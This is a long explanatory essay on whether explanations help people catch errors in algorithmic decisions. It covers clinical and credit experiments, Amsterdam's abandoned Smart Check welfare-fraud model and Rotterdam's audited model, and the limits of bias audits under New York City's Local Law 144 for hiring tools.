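A hospital can find the age-based model's errors by testing it on patients whose diagnoses are known, without asking anyone to interpret a heat map. Suppose it tests the model on 1,000 patients aged 80 or over, 300 of whom have pneumonia. The model rates pneumonia as likely in all 1,000, so it is wrong about the 700 who don't have it.

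Other critics add that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, once trials have shown that they work. Cinà and colleagues answer that medicine does not treat every tool this way. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, for example, because someone has to understand how they can go wrong.

Their main reply is that hospitals can demand both validation and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, often exclude the kinds of patients doctors later treat, and go out of date. Explanations might let developers discard an implausible model before a trial. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* makes a similar case for heat maps, which can show that a model relies on background texture or traces of image compression. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept this use of explanations, since it examines the model as a whole.

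The disagreement is sharper over individual patients. Cinà and colleagues point out that items in a health record, such as a glucose level, have a clear meaning, unlike pixels. If an explanation shows that the model treated a test result as harmless and the doctor finds it worrying, she has a specific reason to distrust the prediction. Jabbour's trial used only images as explanations, so it does not refute this. But the argument depends on people noticing errors in the model's reasoning when they can see it.

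### Readers of a two-line formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested that assumption in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see its formula, and others saw only its prediction. The model had either two inputs or eight, but both versions made the same predictions for the apartments used to compare the groups.

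The simplest formula added $1,000 for each square foot, $350,000 for each bathroom and a fixed amount. People who saw it were better at guessing the model's predictions. They did not follow them more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better if they had.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. The formula showed that the error came from the two extra bathrooms, which had added $700,000. Yet people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the national average, had the same result.

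Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, warning some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms improved their estimates, and those who saw the formula then did about as well as those who did not. This is good evidence that reviewers need help to notice an unusual case, and that a readable model doesn't provide that help. The formula was still useful to the researchers, who had used it to work out which apartments the model would misprice.

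### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Several recent studies separate the effect of an explanation from that of the advice it accompanies. In an experiment by Nicolson and colleagues, nine sonographers and a doctor estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone and 15.7 days when they saw a model's estimates. Adding explanations, which compared parts of each scan with scans from the training data, reduced the error to 14.3 days, a change that could be due to chance. Some participants did worse with explanations, and neither their age nor their experience predicted which ones would.

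The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions, but only to 88.5 per cent when heat maps were added. Haag's (2024) meta-analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, also found that people did better with explained advice than with no advice, but that the explanations were not the main reason.

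An average improvement can also hide a failure to catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. When the advice was wrong, 40.0 per cent overrode it without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference small enough to be chance. If the advice is right three quarters of the time, the share of good responses rises:

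- without explanations: 0.75 × 69.9 + 0.25 × 40.0 = 62.4 per cent
- with explanations: 0.75 × 74.6 + 0.25 × 37.7 = 65.4 per cent

If the advice is right only a quarter of the time, the same rates give 47.5 per cent without explanations and 46.9 per cent with them. With explanations, people agreed with the advice somewhat more often, which helps when the model is usually right, but they did not become better at telling good advice from bad.

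Supporting evidence can have the same effect as an explanation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then looked at a language model's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The model was right far more often when physicians judged that at least one source supported its answer.

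Physicians more often gave up a correct answer when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the level of support at random, so physicians already persuaded by an answer may have judged its sources more generously. Still, committing to an answer first, which had helped people in the apartment study, did not protect these physicians.

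Explanations have sometimes helped people reject wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites an experiment in which clinicians given explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Features associated with better-judged trust included relevant explanations, signals of the model's confidence and feedback on its performance. Expertise may matter too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found experienced physicians more resistant than lay people to wrong advice about skin conditions when it came with explanations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also had favourable results, but it tested only correct advice, so it doesn't show whether explanations help people catch errors.

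Adding a human reviewer does not reliably improve on the model either. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Those averages do not show whether reviewers catch rare but serious mistakes, which may be the reason to have reviewers.

### Applicants judging a refusal

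Unlike reviewers, people affected by a decision know their own circumstances and have a reason to object. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reports an experiment in which 8,860 adults were asked to imagine being the applicant in five credit decisions. They had to accept or challenge each decision and earned money for correct answers.

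Everyone saw the applicant's details. One group also saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, with the average for past applicants. The other three groups saw which factors the algorithm had used and how important they were, and one of these three also saw the algorithm's exact rule. The table gives the first group's rate of correct answers and the other groups' differences from it in percentage points.

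| Decision | All available data | Factors used | Factors and data details | Factors, data details and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal that relied too heavily on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant factor | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

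Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning slightly helped people find a wrong entry, but made them more willing to accept a bad rule. In the case with the bad rule, the algorithm had ignored an income of £280,000. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the reasoning checked whether the algorithm had followed it, and thought less about whether it made sense. Adding the exact rule made this worse.

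People who saw the reasoning were also 4 to 6 percentage points more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, although they were worse at doing so overall. Babic and colleagues had warned of such "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it did not test whether an explanation is better than none. Participants also judged imaginary finances, and a real applicant with an income of £280,000 a year would probably be less willing to accept a refusal. The result for wrong data is more encouraging, because more than nine in ten people in every group challenged a refusal based on a debt collection record that the applicant did not have. But they could see both the false entry and the true one. An American refusal notice may name the factor without giving the value on file,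 which would make the mistake harder to spot.

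## Testing a whole system: welfare checks in Amsterdam

The doctors and credit applicants in those experiments saw one explanation at a time and often missed a bad rule. Officials in Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick welfare applications for investigation. To look for faults, they measured how often it was wrong about each group of applicants, first on earlier applications and then in a live trial. They abandoned the model when they could not rule out discrimination.

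### A readable model for choosing whom to investigate

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), part of a joint inquiry by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a system to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of faulty applications and save €2.4 million a year.

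The city chose an explainable boosting machine, the same kind of interpretable model that Bin Tareaf and colleagues used to predict heart attacks. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 facts, such as her assets, her earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out sex and nationality, and tried to leave out stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

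A flag alone did not determine the outcome. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, one employee then checked whether the application deserved an investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided about the benefit. Because of these steps, an applicant might have had no right under the GDPR to an explanation of her flag.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from caseworkers' opinions of what was worth investigating. The city admitted that these opinions were partly subjective. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with foreigners, the model could have learned the same bias. Caseworkers had also marked more than half of the training records as worth investigating, whereas they normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

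In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council objected to the use of age as a sign of risk, and the developers removed it along with some other inputs. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's data. Its members could object to age because they had seen the list of inputs before the model was used to assess anyone, which is a form of system-level transparency.

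### Four ways to count wrongful flags

The city tried the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong. Lighthouse Reports published error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which the table converts into people per 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
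|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Needed no investigation | 530 | 403 |
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Share flagged | 346 / 1,000 = 35% | 530 / 1,000 = 53% |
| False positive share | 137 / 1,000 = 14% | 177 / 1,000 = 18% |
| False positive rate | 137 / 530 = 26% | 177 / 403 = 44% |
| False discovery rate | 137 / 346 = 40% | 177 / 530 = 33% |

The false positive share is the chance that the model wrongly flags an applicant from the group. The false positive rate is the same chance for someone whose application is in order. The false discovery rate is the chance that a flag is a mistake. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures in the table, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because flags against them were more often mistaken.

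The city decided to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. By the city's measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western nationality, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

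A model cannot equalise all these measures if a larger share of one group's applications deserves investigation. Suppose the false positive rate were 30 per cent for both groups in the table. The model would then wrongly flag 159 Dutch applicants and 121 others per 1,000, so the false positive shares would differ. If it also flagged 400 per 1,000 in each group, 40 per cent of the flags on Dutch applicants would be mistaken, compared with 30 per cent for others. The arithmetic rules out closing every gap at once, but it does not support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing one gap always widens another. If the model had flagged 455 non-Dutch applicants instead of 530, and 160 of those 455 wrongly, all four gaps would have been narrower.

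The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### The correction and the live trial

The developers tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training records, making some count for more than others. In an invented example, caseworkers have marked 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. The developers could give each of the 60 marked non-Western applicants a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each of the other 40 a weight of 50/40, or 1.25. Among Western applicants, the 40 marked would each get 1.25 and the other 60 would each get 0.83. Marked applicants would then make up half of each group's total weight, and a model trained on the weighted records would be less likely to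 treat facts correlated with nationality as signs of risk.

After the reweighting, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates had grown. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too. The city did not know this because it had not compared applicants with and without children.

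Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still treat migrant women unfairly. Checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical. Six characteristics with two values each make 64 groups. The live trial covered nearly 1,600 applications, so each group would contain about 25 on average.

That trial ran in the spring and summer of 2023, on real applications and with real consequences. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The model also led to more investigations, though the city had wanted fewer. It was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low for applicants who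 were much less often at fault than the people in the training records. The city could have corrected that by raising the cut-off, but the new bias was harder to explain.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model performed better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' figures are more detailed, but "inconclusive" may be a fair description of a trial this small. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for instance, the women's rate would be 22 per cent higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time.

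In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the trial. Paul de Koning, who managed it, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He and others would have liked about 12 more months to improve the model. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

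Applications went back to caseworkers. The city had measured their bias but had not corrected it. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the city council, sets out Groot Wassink's plan to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias affected the choice of whom to investigate. Random checks would also help anyone auditing a model. Investigators normally learn little about people nobody suspected, so records of past investigations don't reliably show how many faulty applications a model misses.

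### Why no applicant could have seen the pattern

Smart Check could have given each applicant a faithful explanation. This kind of model adds up the contributions of facts about a person and converts the total t into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). A hypothetical applicant might get +0.5 for having three recent addresses, +0.1 for an earlier application and −0.3 for her assets. Her total is 0.3 and her score is 0.57, just above the cut-off. If one of the addresses is a clerical error, she should get only +0.3 for the other two. Her correct total is then 0.1 and her score is 0.52, which is below the cut-off, so the model should not have flagged her. The explanation would show her that the model had counted three addresses, so she could spot the error and contest the flag.

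She would learn nothing about bias from the explanation. A Dutch and a non-Dutch applicant with the same 15 facts would get the same score and the same reasons. Nationality was not an input, so changing hers and running the model again would change nothing, even though this kind of test exposed discrimination in language models' hiring decisions.

The bias could arise because some groups more often have the facts that raise a score. Imagine that the model flags everyone with three recent addresses, and that among applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, 10 of 100 Dutch people and 20 of 100 non-Dutch people have had that many. All 30 would get the same true explanation. The non-Dutch applicants are wrongly flagged at twice the rate, but someone would have to know everyone's nationality and what each investigation found to discover this. Even if the 30 people pooled their explanations,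 they could not calculate the rate for either group without also knowing how many applicants the model had not flagged.

Seeing the whole model would not have been enough either. The city had all of the model's curves, and the journalists had several versions of the model, but the reversal appeared only when the model scored new applicants and investigators checked the results.

### What outsiders found in Rotterdam

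From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a more complex model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a summary of a 2021 report by the city's audit office, found that people called in for a check could not properly see what part the algorithm had played. It also warned that the model might be biased because it used low literacy, which can stand in for a migrant background.

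Journalists later ran the model on two copies of its training records, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, reports that women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the high-risk range. In a similar test, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to score in that range as people with good Dutch. When the journalists changed several facts together, migrant mothers were more than five times as likely to score in that range as single Dutch men.

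The researchers also compared the actual groups. Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of all the records. But when the researchers gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other facts that tend to go with having children.

Rotterdam's model used sex as an input, so a woman could have discovered how it affected her score if the city had rerun her file as a man's. Being young raised a person's score more than anything else did, yet only 52 people in the training records were under 27, when a representative sample would have contained about 880. A young person could not have discovered this shortage from their own case, and the journalists could see it only because they had the training data.

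Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code, and it handed over the model itself when it faced possible court action. It refused to release the training data but sent charts of them, and the code behind the charts accidentally included the real records, without names. The records did not show who had broken the rules, so Braun and colleagues could compare how often the model flagged each group but not how often it was wrong about them. They therefore could not have calculated the bottom three rows of the Amsterdam table.

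Some of the bias may have been detectable without data. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam could have identified the bias before launch by examining the categories its model used and their history in Dutch welfare policy. Amsterdam's Participation Council had done something similar when it objected to the use of age. But studying the categories would probably not have shown that Smart Check's bias would reverse.

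### The case for judging whole systems

Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", the false impression that an explanation gives people a remedy. People generally lack the time, money and expertise to act on what they are told. The Dutch cases support this warning, since a welfare applicant would have had to do alone what took a team of journalists nearly two years. As well as assessing systems before use, Edwards and Veale would rely on certification and on organisations that can act for many people at once.

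The philosopher Elanor Taylor reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023). She argues that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, for an automated system to provide what people have moral reasons to want from an explanation. Someone refused a benefit may want to know that the decision rested on good reasons, and a list of the facts that raised her score does not establish that. Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead, because she thinks this would better secure what people hoped to gain from explanations.

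This fits Smart Check well, because its reasons were available and the problem was its outcomes. But judging outcomes requires a way to tell which ones are right. Amsterdam counted a flag as wrongful when its own investigators saw no need for an investigation. If the investigators were harsher on one group, they would have counted some wrongful flags against that group as correct, and the audit would have understated the bias. The difficulty was more extreme in Houston, which defined a good teacher by the score it was supposed to be checking.

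Some legal scholars read the GDPR itself as requiring organisations to examine whole systems. Casey, Farhangi and Vogl (2019), in *Rethinking Explainable Machines*, stress regulators' powers to investigate and the duty to carry out impact assessments, and expect these to lead companies to audit their algorithms. Kaminski and Malgieri (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, see the impact assessment as a continuing process that can connect information about the system with explanations for individuals. Under Article 35, an organisation must assess high-risk processing before it starts and review the assessment when the risk changes. Unlike Article 22, Article 35 can apply even if an employee makes the final decision.

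Amsterdam's experience shows why it is important to keep assessing a system after it has been approved. The city carried out a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment, and its data protection officer, a municipal data commission and Deloitte all approved the project. The problems that ended the project appeared only in the live trial. Without that trial, even a careful assessment on paper could have let the model into permanent use.

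### What an audit depends on

The Amsterdam audit was possible because the city wanted to be open. European data protection law prevented the city from giving the journalists individual applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how they agreed that the journalists would write the tests and city staff would run them on the real data and send back totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, though the journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

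Outsiders elsewhere often get much less access. Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit, obtained contracts for a fraud-detection system that required validation tests. When it asked for the test results, agencies resisted or said the results were confidential. The trade secrets that kept CK and the Houston teachers from checking their scores can also block an audit, unless the law gives the auditor access.

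An organisation that controls the audit of its system can also choose how to measure fairness. Amsterdam chose its measure for a defensible reason, but a less scrupulous city with the same first model could have published only the false discovery rates and claimed that the model treated non-Dutch applicants fairly. A law can limit this choice by prescribing the measure, as New York City's rules for hiring tools do. Publishing the counts behind the rates would let other people calculate the measures they prefer.

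Someone also has to run the tests and act on the results. Rotterdam's code included a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had never used it. Feathers describes Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, which had an error rate of 93 per cent and wrongly denied benefits to tens of thousands of people. In 2021 more than 30 state legislators proposed an independent audit, but their bill died in committee. Amsterdam stopped its model but has not kept the public record up to date. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

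### The applicant with a wrongful flag

Equal error rates do not protect individual applicants from errors. Amsterdam could have met its own standard by wrongly flagging 177 people per 1,000 in both groups. That would have spared no non-Dutch applicants and added 40 needless investigations per 1,000 Dutch applicants. A good audit would report the total number of errors as well as the gap between groups, but an applicant whose file contains a false address would still face an investigation under the fairest model the city could build.

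An applicant also cannot learn from the error rates whether her own flag is a mistake. If a Dutch applicant knew the false discovery rate, she would know that her flag had a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. That might make an investigator more cautious, but it would not show him what to correct. The results might support a group lawsuit or persuade a city to drop a model, but by then she may have waited weeks for her money and let inspectors into her home. Rotterdam's residents got a full account of their model six years after the city began using it.

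Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor whom Feathers interviewed, argues that people who lose a benefit cannot challenge the decision unless they can identify the reason for it. She also wants governments to disclose the inputs and weights of any system that can take away someone's liberty or property. Smart Check could have supplied the reason on the day it flagged someone. That would have been more useful to the invented applicant with the false address than any of the error rates, if someone at the city was willing to correct her file and run the model again.

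## Mandatory bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

Amsterdam tested its welfare model for bias voluntarily, but New York City has required such tests of some hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, employers must commission a yearly audit of these tools and publish a summary. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, call the law the first to set up independent audits of commercial AI systems.

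### What employers must do

The law covers software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion, if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets out the department's rules with the statute. Under these rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

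An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the developer or have a financial interest in either. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

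None of this gives a rejected candidate the reasons for the decision. She receives the notice before the tool scores her, so she may learn from it that the tool assesses communication skills, but not that it rated hers as poor. She may ask for a different selection process, but Groves and colleagues point out that the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

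### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who go forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In this invented example, the job requires a licence and the tool selects only people who have one.

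| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 150 |
| Selected | 60 | 27 |
| Selection rate | 60 / 200 = 30% | 27 / 150 = 18% |
| Impact ratio | 30 / 30 = 1.00 | 18 / 30 = 0.60 |
| Applicants with the licence | 80 | 36 |
| Share of licence holders selected | 60 / 80 = 75% | 27 / 36 = 75% |

The auditor must do this for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. Checking the combinations partly addresses Hans de Zwart's warning in Amsterdam about migrant women.

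American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Group B would reach 0.8 if the tool selected 36 of its members instead of 27. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.60 must publish it but may keep using the tool unchanged. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and enforcing them is left to other authorities or to candidates who sue.

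### What the ratio misses

The required audit does not include the last two rows of the table. Those rows show that the tool treated licence holders in both groups alike, so the gap came from the licence requirement. Someone would still have to decide whether the job needs the licence, and the ratio doesn't help with that. Unlike the tests that changed only the name on a CV, the ratio mixes any effect of race or sex with every other difference between the groups' applications.

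A good ratio also doesn't prove that a tool is good. An employer that chose applicants at random would score close to 1.00 in large groups, while rejecting many of its best applicants. Amsterdam checked how many of its model's flags were wrong, but New York's auditors don't have to check whether a tool rejected people who could have done the job. They also don't have to look at age or disability, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could still have perfect ratios for sex and race.

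Statistics are less reliable for small groups. The city's rules include an example with 23 ratios, and the only one below 0.8 is for Native American women, at 0.789. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and these women make up 0.7 per cent. The exemption has a sound statistical basis, but in the city's example it would let the auditor leave out the only ratio below 0.8.

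When a tool gives scores and leaves the cut-off to the employer, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median for all applicants. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 in each group score above the median. The ratio of the two groups' rates is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of those come from one group and 4 from the other, the ratio of interview rates is 4% / 16% = 0.25. For this reason, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring disparities across the full range of scores.

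### How many employers published an audit

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that the students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the rest are violating the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." The students also did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent directly to applicants. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied,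 and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

Gerchick and colleagues ran a longer search, until November 2024, and found only 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one. The law requires a new audit every year that a tool is in use, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for just 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

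Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from what they counted. Wright and colleagues counted ratios and found 9 of 386 below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits and found that 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. If each of the 23 ratios in an audit like the city's example had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42 per cent of such audits would contain at least one ratio that low.

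Both sets of results probably make the tools look fairer than they are, because employers decide what to publish. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

Missing data make the published ratios less certain still. In 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x more applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

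s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose another 50 people in the invented example had applied without stating their group, and all 50 belonged to Group B. If the tool rejected them all, Group B's selection rate would be 27 / 200 = 13.5 per cent and its ratio 0.45. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 77 / 200 = 38.5 per cent, higher than Group A's. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios they could test this way might really be below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants were spread across groups like the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

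Some audits used little data from the employer that posted them. The rules allow employers that use the same tool to pool their data, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer itself. If there is too little real data, an auditor may use test data. At least one auditor filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results didn't measure how the tool scores applicants.

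### Enforcement, and changes in 2026

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and that three quarters of test calls about hiring tools were misdirected. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a seller of compliance documents. The Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI. Wright and colleagues had described the same difficulty for students searching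 online.

The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI carries out these bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement. The law was still in force in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) reviewed it. The department now has a larger budget and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The added money and staff may help, but they don't change the definition that lets employers exempt themselves from the law. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients from November, advises companies to inventory their hiring tools before the department contacts them. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools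 affect employees.

### Why the duty produced so little

Whether the law applies depends on how an employer uses a tool, which outsiders, including candidates, can't see. Two companies could rent the same CV-scoring software and have different obligations. A company that gives the score a weight of 40 per cent and two other criteria 30 per cent each needs an audit, but one that gives the score 30 per cent and the other criteria 35 per cent each doesn't. Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 17 auditors and other experts, found that developers and large employers had lobbied for a narrow definition. Civil society groups had warned that the wording would let employers exempt themselves.

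An employer that complies takes a risk, because a rejected candidate or a federal regulator could use a published ratio of 0.60 as evidence against it. The largest fine for a year of continuous violation is about $547,500 (365 × $1,500), and Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination case could cost much more. Since the city was unlikely to notice a missing audit, a cautious lawyer might well have advised against publishing.

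Auditors have little power to insist on good data. The law puts duties only on employers, but the developer usually holds the records, and auditors described developers who refused to share them or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would have been easy to pick the rows of data that gave "stellar results". Some audits used names to guess applicants' race or sex, which the rules prohibit. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split between men and women. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to decide how they get access to a tool and what evidence they collect.

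The ban on financial interests does not make auditors fully independent, because the client still chooses and pays them. Some also sell advice on preparing for audits or using AI responsibly, and may not want to upset a client who buys it. Two interviewees pointed out that American law forbids financial auditors to sell certain other services to the companies they audit. New York has no such rule for bias auditors and no body that licenses them.

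That left candidates to report violations, and they had little information. A candidate who gets no notice can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or has no tool to disclose. If she finds an audit, it covers groups rather than her own application. Local Law 144 also gives her no new right to sue. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the department when they published their study.

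### What a stronger law could fix

Most of these failings are specific to this statute. Wright and colleagues propose defining a covered tool by what it does, so that any software that scores or ranks candidates would need an audit, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and putting all audits in one public archive. Missing audits would then be much easier to spot, especially if developers also had to report their customers. New York City had limited power over developers based elsewhere, but a state or national law could reach more of them.

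The law could also give auditors the right to run their own tests on a tool, through a controlled connection that keeps its code secret. They could then submit the same CV under different names, which would show far more about why the groups' results differ than the impact ratio does. Groves and colleagues suggest professional standards and an oversight board like the one for American financial auditors. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that auditors examine how the organisation manages the tool's risks, as well as calculate the ratio.

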